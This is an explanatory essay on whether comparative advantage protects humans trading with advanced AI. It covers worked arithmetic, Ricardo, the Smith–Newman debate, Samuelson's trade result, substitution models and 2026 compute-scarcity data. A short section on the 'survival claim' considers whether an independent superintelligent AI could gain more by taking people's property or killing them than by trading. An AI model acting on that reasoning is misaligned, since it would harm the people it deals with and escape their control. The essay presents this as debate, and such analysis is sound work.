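# Comparative Advantage and Trade Between Humans and Advanced AI: When It Protects the Weaker Party and When It Does Not

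## What comparative advantage says, with a worked example

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. David Ricardo gave it its classic form in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) to explain trade between countries, but it applies to any two producers. In recent years, a number of writers have applied it to trade between people and AI systems that outperform people at every task. Some conclude that people would keep well-paid work in such a world, often along with the further conclusion that a powerful AI would rather trade with people than harm them. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to confirm the principle, but whether either conclusion follows depends on exactly what the arithmetic establishes.

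### One person and one machine

Suppose that in an hour a person can make 1 design or 2 meals, and an AI machine can make 100 designs or 20 meals. An absolute advantage is the ability to produce more of a good than another party from the same time or resources. The machine has an absolute advantage in both goods, because it designs 100 times as fast as the person and cooks 10 times as fast.

The machine's greater speed at both tasks doesn't settle who should do the work, because an hour it spends cooking is an hour it can't spend designing. The opportunity cost of something is the value of the best alternative given up to get it. A person takes half an hour to cook a meal and so gives up half a design. The machine takes only three minutes, but in that time it could have produced 5 designs. The machine's meal therefore has ten times the opportunity cost of the person's.

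| | Output in one hour | Cost of one meal | Cost of one design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 1 design or 2 meals | ½ design | 2 meals |
| AI machine | 100 designs or 20 meals | 5 designs | ⅕ of a meal |

A party has a comparative advantage in a good if it can produce that good at a lower opportunity cost than the other party. Here the person has it in meals and the machine in designs. With two goods, neither party can have a comparative advantage in both, because the opportunity cost of a design in meals is the reciprocal of the opportunity cost of a meal in designs. The party that gives up less to make one good therefore gives up more to make the other, so being worse at producing both never rules a party out of trade.

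Trade offers no gain when both sides give up the same amount of one good to make another. If the machine could make 100 designs or 200 meals an hour, it would still far outproduce the person at both tasks, but each would give up half a design to make a meal. If the machine could make 400 meals an hour instead, the roles would reverse, and the machine should cook while the person designs.

### What a trade does

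A person working alone might spend half an hour cooking and half an hour designing, and end up with 1 meal and half a design. If the same person trades with the original machine at a rate of 2 designs per meal, they can cook for the whole hour, make 2 meals, trade one and end up with 1 meal and 2 designs.

Suppose the machine's operator also wants one meal. Without trade, the machine spends three minutes cooking it and the rest of the hour making 95 designs. With trade, the machine makes 100 designs and the operator gives the person 2 of them for a meal, which leaves the operator with the meal and 98 designs. The gains from trade are what the parties have with trade beyond what they would have without it. Here they come to 4.5 designs, of which the person gets 1.5 and the operator gets 3. Neither the person nor the machine works longer or faster. The extra designs exist because the person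 gives up only half a design to cook the meal, while the machine would give up 5.

The price decides who gets them:

| Price of a meal | Person has 1 meal and | Machine's side has 1 meal and |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No trade | 0.5 designs | 95 designs |
| 0.5 designs | 0.5 designs | 99.5 designs |
| 2 designs | 2 designs | 98 designs |
| 4 designs | 4 designs | 96 designs |
| 5 designs | 5 designs | 95 designs |

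Both sides are better off than before if a meal trades for more than half a design and less than 5 designs. Above 5, the machine's side would do better to cook its own meal, and below half a design, the person would do better to make their own designs than to sell meals for them.

The two sides have opposing interests within that range. CORE Econ, a project that publishes free economics textbooks, works through a similar case with two farmers in *Comparative advantage, specialization, and markets*. Greta can grow 1,250 apples or 50 tons of wheat in a year, and Carlos, on poorer land, can grow 1,000 apples or 20 tons. If she sells him 15 tons at 40 apples a ton, both eat more apples and more wheat than they did on their own. If the price falls to 35 apples a ton and she sells 16 tons, both are still better off than without trade, but Carlos has more of each good than under the first bargain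 and Greta has less of each. She would refuse 20 apples a ton, because she can grow 25 apples with the land and time it takes her to grow a ton of wheat. A companion chapter, CORE Econ's *Specialization, comparative advantage, and markets*, calls the general pattern the principle of mutual gains and conflicts from exchange.

### Ricardo's version, and a condition he attached to it

In Ricardo's example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine, while Portugal needs 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal is better at both. Yet if England trades its cloth for Portugal's wine, England gets for the work of 100 men wine that would have taken 120 at home, and Portugal gets for the work of 80 men cloth that would have taken 90. In a footnote, Ricardo applied the same reasoning to individuals. If one man is better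 than another at making both hats and shoes, by a fifth in hats and a third in shoes, both benefit when he makes only shoes and the other makes only hats.

Ricardo counted in labour, and the phrase "opportunity cost" came later. In 1930 the economist Gottfried Haberler restated the theory in terms of goods forgone, and students now learn it in that form.

Ricardo noticed that a change in one country alone can end a pattern of trade. If England discovers a good enough way to make wine, it stops exchanging cloth for Portuguese wine, even though nothing has changed in Portugal. With a still bigger improvement, England might export wine and import cloth instead. Comparative advantage describes a pair of producers at a given moment, so a person who has it in cooking this year can lose it if the machine's abilities change, without becoming a worse cook.

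Ricardo also explained why England keeps any cloth industry at all. He granted that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would be better off still if the capital and labour in English cloth-making moved to Portugal and both goods were made there. He thought this would happen between Yorkshire and London, because capital within a country moves to wherever it earns most. Between countries, he argued, it mostly stays put, because owners fear for property they can't watch over and people dislike leaving home. So in his example the less productive country has a trading partner partly because its resources don't move to where they would produce more. The designs-and-meals example implicitly makes the same assumption, that the person's hour, kitchen and ingredients stay with the person.

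### Why the small side can gain the most

So far the price could sit anywhere in the range. In a competitive market, the numbers on each side pin it down.

Suppose there are ten people and a thousand machines with many different owners, and buyers want 1,000 meals an hour. The ten people can cook 20 of these, so 49 machines have to cook the other 980. An owner will use a machine for cooking only if each meal sells for at least the 5 designs the machine could have made instead. The price can't stay much higher than that, because at 6 designs a meal every owner would switch from designing to cooking. It therefore settles at 5 designs. Meals cooked by people are just as good and sell for the same price, so a person's hour, which yields 2 meals, is worth 10 designs, up from 1 when the person worked alone.

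At that price the whole gain goes to the people. The machines' owners are as well off buying a meal as having a machine cook it (bottom row of the table). If there were instead one machine among ten thousand people who cook and design for each other, the price would stay at half a design, an hour of the machine's work would buy 200 meals instead of 20, and its owner would collect the gain. The benefit goes to the side that is too small to move the other side's price. This is the theory's most encouraging feature for anyone who expects to be the weaker party, but it depends on competition among the owners. A single owner of all thousand machines could try to hold the price down.

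The size of the gain also depends on whether we measure it in designs or meals. In designs, the value of the person's hour has risen from 1 to 10. A machine's hour is worth 100, so the person earns a tenth of what a machine earns, which is the ratio of their cooking speeds. In meals, the person's hour is still worth 2 at every price in the range, because making designs and trading them would never get the person more meals than cooking does. Someone who wants only food therefore gains nothing from the trade.

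Gains from trade require each side to shift toward the good it gives up less to make. Neither side has to stop making the other good altogether, though people often take that from Ricardo's example, so machines can carry on cooking and still leave room for a human cook. In the case just described, 49 of the thousand machines are cooking, and the people gain more than they would at any lower price. CORE Econ give a small-scale version in which two students, Abed and Britta, need slides and text for a class project. In an hour, Abed can make 4 slides or write 300 words, and Britta can make 5 slides or write 600 words. When both split their time evenly, they produce 4.5 slides and 450 words an hour. If Abed makes only slides, while Britta makes one slide an hour and writes for the remaining 48 minutes, they produce 5 slides and 480 words, even though only Abed, the slower student, has specialised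 completely.

### Better off than what?

The gains so far are a weaker guarantee than they sound, because each is a gain only over the no-trade option (autarky), which is what a party can produce alone with the resources it now holds. A party that can turn down a price and go back to producing for itself won't accept a bargain that leaves it with less than that.

The no-trade option can differ from the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off people were before advanced AI existed. Suppose a designer who can't cook lives among people who can do both at the rates given above. Before the machines arrive, one design buys 2 meals. Once there are enough machines to set the price at 5 designs a meal, one design buys a fifth of a meal. The theorem still holds, because without trade the designer would have no meals, but the designer's income measured in meals has fallen by 90%.

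The arithmetic also does not ensure that the gain is enough to live on. If the person needs 3 meals for every hour worked to stay alive, no price in the range will be enough, because the hour is worth 2. Ricardo's reasoning about cloth and wine does not include a subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. Commenters on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that comparative advantage may guarantee a person work, but not work that pays enough to eat. A May 2026 essay on Econlib, an economics website, argues that people will keep a place in the economy, but concedes that the principle does not determine how the two sides divide the benefits.

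The theorem also assumes that each party can decline to trade and then be left alone. Bargaining theorists use a broader notion, the disagreement point, which is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails, including the effects of anything the other may do to it. In Ricardo's example the disagreement point is the same as the no-trade option, since an England that sells no cloth makes its own wine. The two differ when one side can use force. If the machine's side could compel the person to cook, the most efficient arrangement would still be for the person to cook and the machine to design, and total output would be the same, but the person wouldn't be paid. Comparative advantage identifies the best use of everybody's time, but it gives the weaker party a share only if that party can refuse.

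### Two claims that use the same arithmetic

The calculations above are the same whether the machine has a human owner or acts on its own behalf. This has caused a lot of confusion, because people use the result to support two claims that have little else in common.

The wage claim is that people would still earn good wages after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do all the work that people can do. It assumes that humans own the AI, property rights hold, and people sell their work in a market. The economist David Deming, dean of Harvard College, argued on his podcast in the summer of 2026 that work would not disappear even if machines became better than people at literally everything. His argument rests on comparative advantage, which the economist Paul Samuelson once gave as an example of an idea that is true but not trivial. *AGI will not make labor worthless*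 argues similarly that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI systems, so they can specialise, trade with them and become more productive as the AI workforce grows. Econlib compares AI to a master weaver who leaves the winding of bobbins to an apprentice because the master's hours at the loom are worth too much. In AI's case, the resource too valuable to waste is compute, the computing capacity it runs on.

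The survival claim holds that an AI acting as an independent party, with its own resources and aims, would find it more profitable to trade with people than to harm them. The claim is usually about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) rejects this claim, which he expects his readers to hope is true. A post titled *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues that comparative advantage gives the AI a reason to trade with people if they already have some guarantee of their safety, but that the prospect of trade doesn't supply that guarantee.

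Either claim can fail without the other. Human wages could collapse without anyone coming to harm, if the owners of AI, or governments that tax them, support everyone else out of the proceeds. An independent AI might also have plenty of profitable uses for human labour and still gain more by taking what people have. What happens to wages is mostly a question of prices. Whether an AI harms people depends on what it is able to do to them and on its alignment, meaning how much weight its goals give to what people want.

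An exchange between Simon Lermen and Séb Krier shows how easily people confuse the two. Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, built a web tool that divides tasks between ten humans and ten AI systems according to comparative advantage. Lermen, in *Comparative advantage and AI*, took it as an endorsement of the idea that people will have jobs alongside superintelligence. Some of his objections were about wages, such as that the number of AI systems won't stay at ten. Others were about survival, such as that the stronger side often does better by seizing things than by buying them. One reader protested that Krier had been talking about AGI and employment, and Lermen reported that Krier doesn't think comparative advantage alone will make AI development go well. On survival, another commenter pointed out that the theorem shows two parties can do at least as well by trading as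 by leaving each other alone, but leaves open whether one of them could do better still by killing the other and taking its property.

Ricardo's result therefore supports claims about good wages or safety only if we add some premises about AI. AI must stay scarce, so that using it for one thing means going without another. Human and AI work must differ enough for their opportunity costs to differ. Humans and AI must not compete for the same land and energy, which is roughly what Ricardo assumed when he kept English capital in England. The AI side must have no cheaper alternative to human workers. Finally, neither side can be able to take what it wants without trading. The wage claim relies on the law for this last premise, but the survival claim needs some other basis for it.

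## The argument that people keep good jobs because AI has better things to do

The best-known defence of the wage claim is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics blogger Noah Smith. Smith accepted that AI may one day outperform people at every task. He still thought it possible, perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people would have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

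Smith starts from a textbook example. A venture capitalist types faster than any secretary but hires one anyway, to free up time for making deals. The secretary has a job only because the venture capitalist's time is limited. Smith calls such a limit a producer-specific constraint, and argues that compute is the equivalent for AI. Every use of AI takes some compute, the world has a finite amount of it at any moment, and human work uses none. As AI gets good at more tasks, those tasks compete for the same compute. Smith argues that the compute will go to the most valuable uses, and people will get paid to do the rest.

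### Smith's doctor

Smith's 2026 repost of the essay includes his original illustration. One unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour's appointment, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same appointment. Using the AI for the appointment means giving up $2,000 of engineering, a net loss of $1,000, even though the AI produces more value as a doctor than the human does. The total is $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, compared with $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can produce elsewhere in that hour if the AI sees the patient. Smith takes the value of the doctor's other work to be much less than $200.

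So the doctor has work, but the figures show only that her pay can't exceed $200 an appointment, since that is the most it is worth to the patient. Smith argues separately that she will be paid well because people will be richer. If AI raises output to $10 million per person, he writes, rich people will readily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. But richer patients can also pay more for an AI doctor, so they will choose the human one only if the AI's time is still too expensive.

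Many readers took Smith to be promising good jobs for everyone however good AI gets. When he reposted the essay, he added a note saying that he had claimed only that this was possible. It could happen, he wrote, if something limits the total amount of AI without limiting people, and he gave two examples: a shortage of compute, and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. (He makes an exception for energy and land because people need them too, so AI could price people out of them.)

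### What the last unit of compute is worth

Technologists often tell Smith that compute will become too cheap for the opportunity cost of using AI on minor tasks to matter. He replies that this cost will keep rising "without limit" however abundant AI becomes, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society demands more from AI.

The mistake in this argument is valuing compute by its best use instead of the least valuable job it is used for. Having an AI see a patient means giving up $2,000 of engineering only if another $2,000 engineering job is waiting for the compute. Once there is enough compute for all of those jobs, the appointment displaces only something less valuable.

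Suppose there are 1,000 engineering jobs worth $2,000 each, 1,000 other jobs worth $500 each and another 1,000 worth $50 each, and that each job takes one unit of compute. If the world has 800 units, they all go to engineering, and the opportunity cost of a unit is $2,000. If it has 1,800, the last 800 go to $500 jobs, and if it has 2,800, the last 800 go to $50 jobs. The total value of AI's work rises from $1.6 million to $2.4 million and then to $2.54 million, while the opportunity cost of a unit falls from $2,000 to $500 and then to $50.

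Smith would presumably reply that the extra wealth makes every job on the list more valuable and adds new ones. This could keep the price of compute steady or raise it, but only if demand grows faster than supply, which greater wealth alone doesn't ensure. If firms can freely build more compute, they will keep adding it until the last unit earns only what it costs to build and run, however valuable the best uses are.

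How much the doctor loses as compute gets cheaper depends on what "five times better" means. If the AI does five times as much of the same medical work in an hour, her hour replaces a fifth of a unit of compute and sells for a fifth of that unit's price. The AI might instead give a better appointment, with each patient wanting only one. A patient who pays $900 for an AI appointment worth $1,000 comes out $100 ahead. The doctor's appointment is worth $200, so she can charge at most $100 to match that.

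| Value of the last use of a unit of compute | Most the doctor can charge if the AI is faster | Most she can charge if the AI's appointment is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $180 | $100 |
| $800 | $160 | $0 |
| $500 | $100 | No patients at any price |
| $50 | $10 | No patients at any price |

If the AI is merely faster than a human doctor, she always has work as a doctor, though her pay eventually falls to $10 an hour. If its appointments are better than hers, she loses her patients while compute is still quite expensive and has to find other work.

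### Newman's objections

The technologist Steve Newman's first objection to Smith, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024), was about the quality of work. Patients won't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon has a higher success rate, and delivery companies won't use human drivers if AI drives more safely. Most jobs also use up valuable resources besides labour, and a worse worker gets less out of them.

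Newman's second objection was the overhead of dealing with people. For many jobs, an AI could finish the work in less time than it takes to explain to a person what's needed, let alone to find the right person and agree a price. In the earlier example, the machine makes 100 designs or 20 meals an hour, so a person who cooks 2 meals in an hour saves it six minutes. If instructing and checking the person takes more than six minutes of the machine's time, the person isn't worth hiring even if they work for free. If the machine becomes ten times faster at both tasks, it still gives up 5 designs for each meal it makes, so the comparative advantage is unchanged, but the person now saves it only 36 seconds.

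One of Newman's readers defended Smith by arguing that if all the available AI is busy with fusion research and curing disease, using it for anything else will be so expensive that people will accept slower and worse human work. This answers the point about quality as long as the last unit of compute is doing something that valuable. It is a weaker answer to the point about overhead, because if an AI has to supervise the human workers, its supervision becomes more expensive too.

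Newman also doubted that people could retrain fast enough, and Smith shares this worry. Smith imagines medicine passing from people to AI and then back to people ten years later, after the medical schools have withered.

The two men then argued by email, and Newman published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (2024). He asked why anyone who cared only about material wealth would forgo new chip factories to keep people alive and working, when the factories would soon pay for themselves. Smith answered that comparative advantage requires a limit on how much compute the world can build, and that whether the limit lasts "depends on technological considerations". He had earlier cited Rock's Law, an observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as a hint that it might. Newman replied that the world could presumably keep building factories despite the rising cost,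 and that firms could build more of the previous kind if the newest ever became unaffordable, and Smith agreed without elaborating.

In the end they broadly agreed. If a natural limit holds back the supply of AI, there should be plenty of work for people. If there is no natural limit, governments could impose one by capping the energy that goes to data centres, or they could share out the wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources, so that people wouldn't need jobs. If none of this happened, a large part of the population could end up destitute, though Smith added that this would also require AI to replace the full range of human skills. Newman said he didn't expect a serious natural limit to appear.

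### How scarce AI is in late 2026

Compute is now scarce, and by some measures getting scarcer. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, more than doubled its data-centre revenue in a year, to $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers renewing leases on its older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports her saying that rents for the newer B300 chip had also risen, by more than 60% since its introduction. The price of tokens, the units in which AI services bill for use, had meanwhile fallen by nearly 60% over roughly six months.

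The rents fit Smith's prediction that compute can become more valuable while AI gets cheaper to use. Kress has an incentive to talk up demand because her company sells chips, but she was describing contracts that customers had signed. But workers compete with the price of finished AI work, which depends on both chip rents and how much chip time the job takes. If chip time falls faster than rents rise, AI undercuts people even as compute becomes scarcer. Falling token prices suggest that this is happening, although newer models may use more tokens per job.

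Memory chips are in especially short supply. SK Hynix, one of three firms that make nearly all the world's DRAM (the working memory in computers), expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü (*Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, 2026). *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) attributes part of the delay in adding capacity to increasingly complex manufacturing. The memory shortage is the kind of bottleneck Smith had in mind, because it limits AI without using up anything people need to live. A shortage of electricity, by contrast, can hurt people as well as limit AI.

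High prices also pay for new supply. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mostly through long-term memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia is also funding plants that package its chips, and one supplier, Kinsus, plans to offer Nvidia more than 3.5 times as much of the material the chips sit on, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). But factories take years to build, and a $13 billion SK Hynix plant won't open until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

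The evidence therefore supports Smith's view for the next few years, but it is a much weaker guide to the world he and Newman were discussing, where AI could do every job. People still build today's chip factories, but in that world AI could build them too, along with the mines and robots that supply them.

### Tabarrok's reply about the horses

Readers raised a different objection to Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless*. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something when engines arrived, and it didn't save them. Tabarrok's *What About The Horses?* (2025) gives three reasons to expect better for people. First, engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task. Second, people can use new technology and machinery to produce more, which horses couldn't do. Third, people own the AI, so they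 can spend the proceeds on things that other people make.

He also took back part of his earlier argument. He had first credited comparative advantage between more and less skilled workers for the rise in wages over the centuries, which happened even though each worker came to compete with far more people. He now thought that technological progress and the accumulation of capital mattered more. He also noted that more AI raises how much a person can produce when people and AI differ as workers, but may make those products so abundant that their prices fall even faster. His optimism therefore depends on several forecasts about technology and spending, and he says the argument isn't a mathematical deduction. He writes that it could fail if reasonably expensive robots of human-like intelligence took many jobs without adding much to technological growth or incomes, or if people came to spend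 most of their income on virtual goods that only AI can make. He thinks both are unlikely.

A commenter on *What about the horses*, the LessWrong version of the post, objected that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. That is true of the software, but each copy needs a chip to run on. As long as all the chips are in use, a new copy has to displace other AI work, so Smith's argument still applies.

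### Oks and his critics

David Oks revived the argument in February 2026 in *Why I'm not worried about AI job loss*. He holds that labour substitution depends on comparative advantage, and that the test is whether adding a person to AI raises output above what AI can produce alone. A person can pass this test and still earn very little. In competitive markets, a worker's pay equals their marginal product, the extra output from adding that worker, so someone who adds a dollar an hour earns a dollar an hour.

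A critic made much the same point a day later in *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026), arguing that comparative advantage cannot be used to predict how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will collect the gains. One commenter thought the critic had misunderstood the theory, but agreed that wages could still fall arbitrarily low. The commenter hoped that prices would fall faster than wages.

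Oks also argued that production can go only as fast as its least efficient part, and that organisations are full of human delays that better AI doesn't remove. The critic considered this bottleneck argument Oks's best point and expected it to hold until about 2029, but less well afterwards, partly because new firms designed around AI won't inherit the old bottlenecks. The argument concerns AI that still needs people to get things done, so it doesn't support Smith's claim, which is about AI that can work without them.

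They also disagreed about the present. The critic cited a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% in relative terms since late 2022, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap for young workers at 19% but found no widespread displacement. Other economic forces may explain part of the gap, as the critic acknowledged about the earlier figures. Still, the figures are consistent with the critic's view that total employment can hold up while particular groups lose out.

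### When a partner's progress hurts

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that in the most straightforward model, wages rise once machines can do everything people can, as long as the machines aren't better at every task by the same proportion. It points out that Italians earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world. But this example only compares trade with no trade. Italians could earn more than they would without trade and still earn less than they did last year.

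Paul Samuelson worked out how this can happen in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004). In his example, the United States has 100 workers, China has 1,000, and everyone spends half their income on each of two goods. An American can make 2 units of the first good or half a unit of the second. A Chinese worker can make a twentieth of a unit of the first or a fifth of a unit of the second. Without trade, the United States has 100 units of the first good and 25 of the second, while China has 25 of the first and 100 of the second. With trade, each country specialises and ends up with 100 units of each good. Samuelson measures a country's real income as the square root of the two quantities multiplied together, so trade doubles each country's real income from 50 to 100.

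If Chinese workers then become four times as productive in the good China exports, Americans benefit from cheaper imports, and their real income doubles again to 200. If Chinese workers instead become 16 times as productive in the good America exports, both countries give up 4 units of the first good to make one of the second, so they have no reason to trade. American real income falls from 100 back to 50, even though American workers are as productive as before.

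The same thing can happen to the person who sells meals to machines. As before, competition among many machines keeps the price of a meal at what a machine gives up to make one:

| What a machine can make in an hour | Price of a meal | What a person's hour (2 meals) fetches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 designs or 2 meals | 50 designs | 100 designs |
| 100 designs or 20 meals | 5 designs | 10 designs |
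| 100 designs or 200 meals | ½ design | 1 design |
| 1,000 designs or 20 meals | 50 designs | 100 designs |

When the machines' output rises from 2 meals an hour to 20, the person's income, measured in designs, falls by 90%. Refusing to trade would still leave them worse off, because an hour of work would then get them only 1 design. Samuelson likewise warned that his result was not an argument for tariffs. At 200 meals an hour, there is no longer any gain from trade.

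Smith's own account of the AI industry gives some reason to expect this kind of progress. He observes that AI developers look for work people would pay for and try to get AI to do it, and that this is almost always work people do now.

The economist Gregory Mankiw accepted the logic of Samuelson's result but doubted its practical importance. In *Can growth in China be bad for the U.S.?* (2006), he pointed out that the harm in the two-good example comes from trade disappearing, while world trade was growing rapidly. Samuelson's appendix already contained a case that avoids this objection. In that case, both countries at first make a third good, and then Chinese productivity in it doubles. America stops making the good and imports all of it, so trade grows, yet American real income falls by about 21%. People could likewise trade more with AI while getting poorer.

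The loss need not be permanent. *Can Productivity Progress in China hurt the US?* extends Samuelson's three-good model and concludes that continuing productivity growth in one country is likely to benefit all its trading partners in the long run. The bottom row of the table shows one way this could happen with people and AI. If machines that make 20 meals an hour become ten times faster at designing, the person's hour buys 100 designs again. An hour of human work buys the most when AI improves fastest at the work it already specialises in, and the least when AI catches up at the work people sell.

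## How different human and AI work must be

How much people can earn by trading with AI depends partly on substitutability, meaning how easily AI work can replace human work. The people selling meals lost income as machines improved because a machine's meal was just as good as theirs. If people had supplied something that machines needed and couldn't make, more machine output would have raised their income.

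### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure substitutability with the elasticity of substitution. If human work becomes 1% more expensive relative to machine work, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machine work to human work. It is zero if firms need the two in fixed proportions, such as one driver per taxi, and infinite if they don't care which they use. A standard formula is

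Y = (H^r + M^r)^(1/r)

where Y is output, H is human work, M is machine work and r is a number no greater than 1. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r), so r = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5 and r = 0.5 gives an elasticity of 2. If r = 1, the two are perfect substitutes and output is just H + M.

The wage is the marginal product of human work, which here equals (Y/H)^(1 − r). Labour's share of income is the wage times H, divided by Y, or (H/Y)^r. The table holds human work at 1 and adds machines. Each cell gives the wage, in units of output, followed by labour's share.

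| Machine work | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 | Perfect substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 (50%) | 2 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| 10 | 0.83 (91%) | 4.2 (24%) | 1 (9%) |
| 100 | 0.98 (99%) | 11 (9%) | 1 (1%) |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, people are the bottleneck. A hundredfold increase in machines doesn't quite double output, from 0.5 to 0.99, and workers get nearly all of that output. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase raises output from 4 to 121. Workers get 11 of that and the machines' owners get 110, so the wage is five and a half times as high, but labour's share has fallen from half to an eleventh. With perfect substitutes, wages stay the same and the owners get all the extra income.

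In this formula, more machines never lower the wage, which rises with output or, if machines and workers are perfect substitutes, stays the same. But if the elasticity is above 1, adding enough machines shrinks labour's share to almost nothing. A forecast that labour's share will collapse therefore does not imply that wages will fall.

The formula, however, treats all human work as one kind. When there are several kinds, some workers can lose badly. Suppose output is the square root of coding times nursing, and AI can code but not nurse. With one coder, one nurse and no AI, output is 1 and each earns 0.5. If AI then adds 99 coders' worth of work, output rises to 10. The nurse earns 5, but the coder earns only 0.05, because coding is now abundant relative to the nursing it must be combined with.

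Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, build a fuller model on this pattern and add a third group, the people who build AI. In their model, wages fall in absolute terms for workers whom AI can replace. Wages rise in line with GDP for workers it can't replace, a group in which they include doctors and teachers, and faster than GDP for the builders. Total output grows, so taxes and transfers could leave everyone better off. But Jackson and Kanik fix in advance which workers AI can replace, and much of the disagreement about AGI is over whether that group will grow to include everyone.

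### If there is always a harder task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model a moving boundary between human and machine work. They break all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computation a machine needs for each task. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so a shortage of any one task limits how much the others can add to output.

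When the threshold rises and machines can do more tasks, output grows because plentiful machines take over work from scarce people. But the displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers what each of them adds. Korinek and Suh illustrate this with an economy that has ten times as much machine capacity as labour and an elasticity of 0.2. By their formula, the wage climbs to nearly seven times its original level as machines take over the first 80% or so of tasks. It then falls by about 85%, returning to its original level by the time machines can do 91%. Only people can do the other 9%, but there are now so many workers for those few tasks that labour is no longer scarce. Beyond this point, some people work alongside machines on tasks that either could do, and everyone earns what a machine earns.

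Building more machines makes people scarce again, so wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital (machines of every kind, including compute). Suppose machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, and that there are always harder tasks left. With the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the race turns out as follows:

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth in wages |
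| --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to what machines earn |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a rate of 9% a year and bad for them beyond it. These percentages come from parameters chosen for illustration, under which capital can grow by 18% a year, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. In the top row, wages grow about as fast as they have in rich countries over the past century, and can do so forever.

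If the complexity of human work has an upper limit, no amount of saving keeps wages from collapsing. Korinek and Suh think such a limit may exist, since the brain's computing capacity is finite. In a simulation where machines can do all human work after 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before year 20. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. With their parameters, wages end up at a little over a third of their starting level. They also simulate a burst of rapid automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages collapse at first but start growing again around year nine, once enough capital has built up.

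This collapse doesn't refute comparative advantage, because Korinek and Suh assume that people and machines are equally productive at every task machines can do. After full automation, they therefore have the same opportunity costs and nothing to gain by trading. If the machines' lead varied from task to task, as Forethought assumes, people could still earn some fraction of what a machine's time costs, but Korinek and Suh's model doesn't show how large that fraction would be.

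Two of Korinek and Suh's extensions have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, technology can improve fast enough to lift wages again after they collapse. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even when there are always harder tasks.

### When people coordinate the machines

People might remain better than AI at getting others to work well together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, calls this ability coordination and distinguishes it from competence at particular tasks. More competent workers raise output per worker in a firm of any size, while better coordination lets the firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims start to lower output per worker.

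Their main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, writers score the reverse, and coordinators score 1 at both. A firm needs both skills, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them, so its weaker skill limits its output most. A coder alone has an overall competence of 1.8, but an equal mix of coders and writers reaches 5. An AI can therefore outperform the average person and still do worse than a team of people with different strengths.

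A copy of the AI costs 1 to run, and anyone who doesn't work in these firms gets 0.25. Pay changes as follows:

| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI beats everyone at coding and writing, but coordinates no better | 0.39 | 0.48 |

When AI matches the average person, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but their pay falls because AI can be copied, which makes them less scarce. When AI becomes superhuman at the tasks, the coordinators earn more than the specialists, but still less than half of what an AI copy costs.

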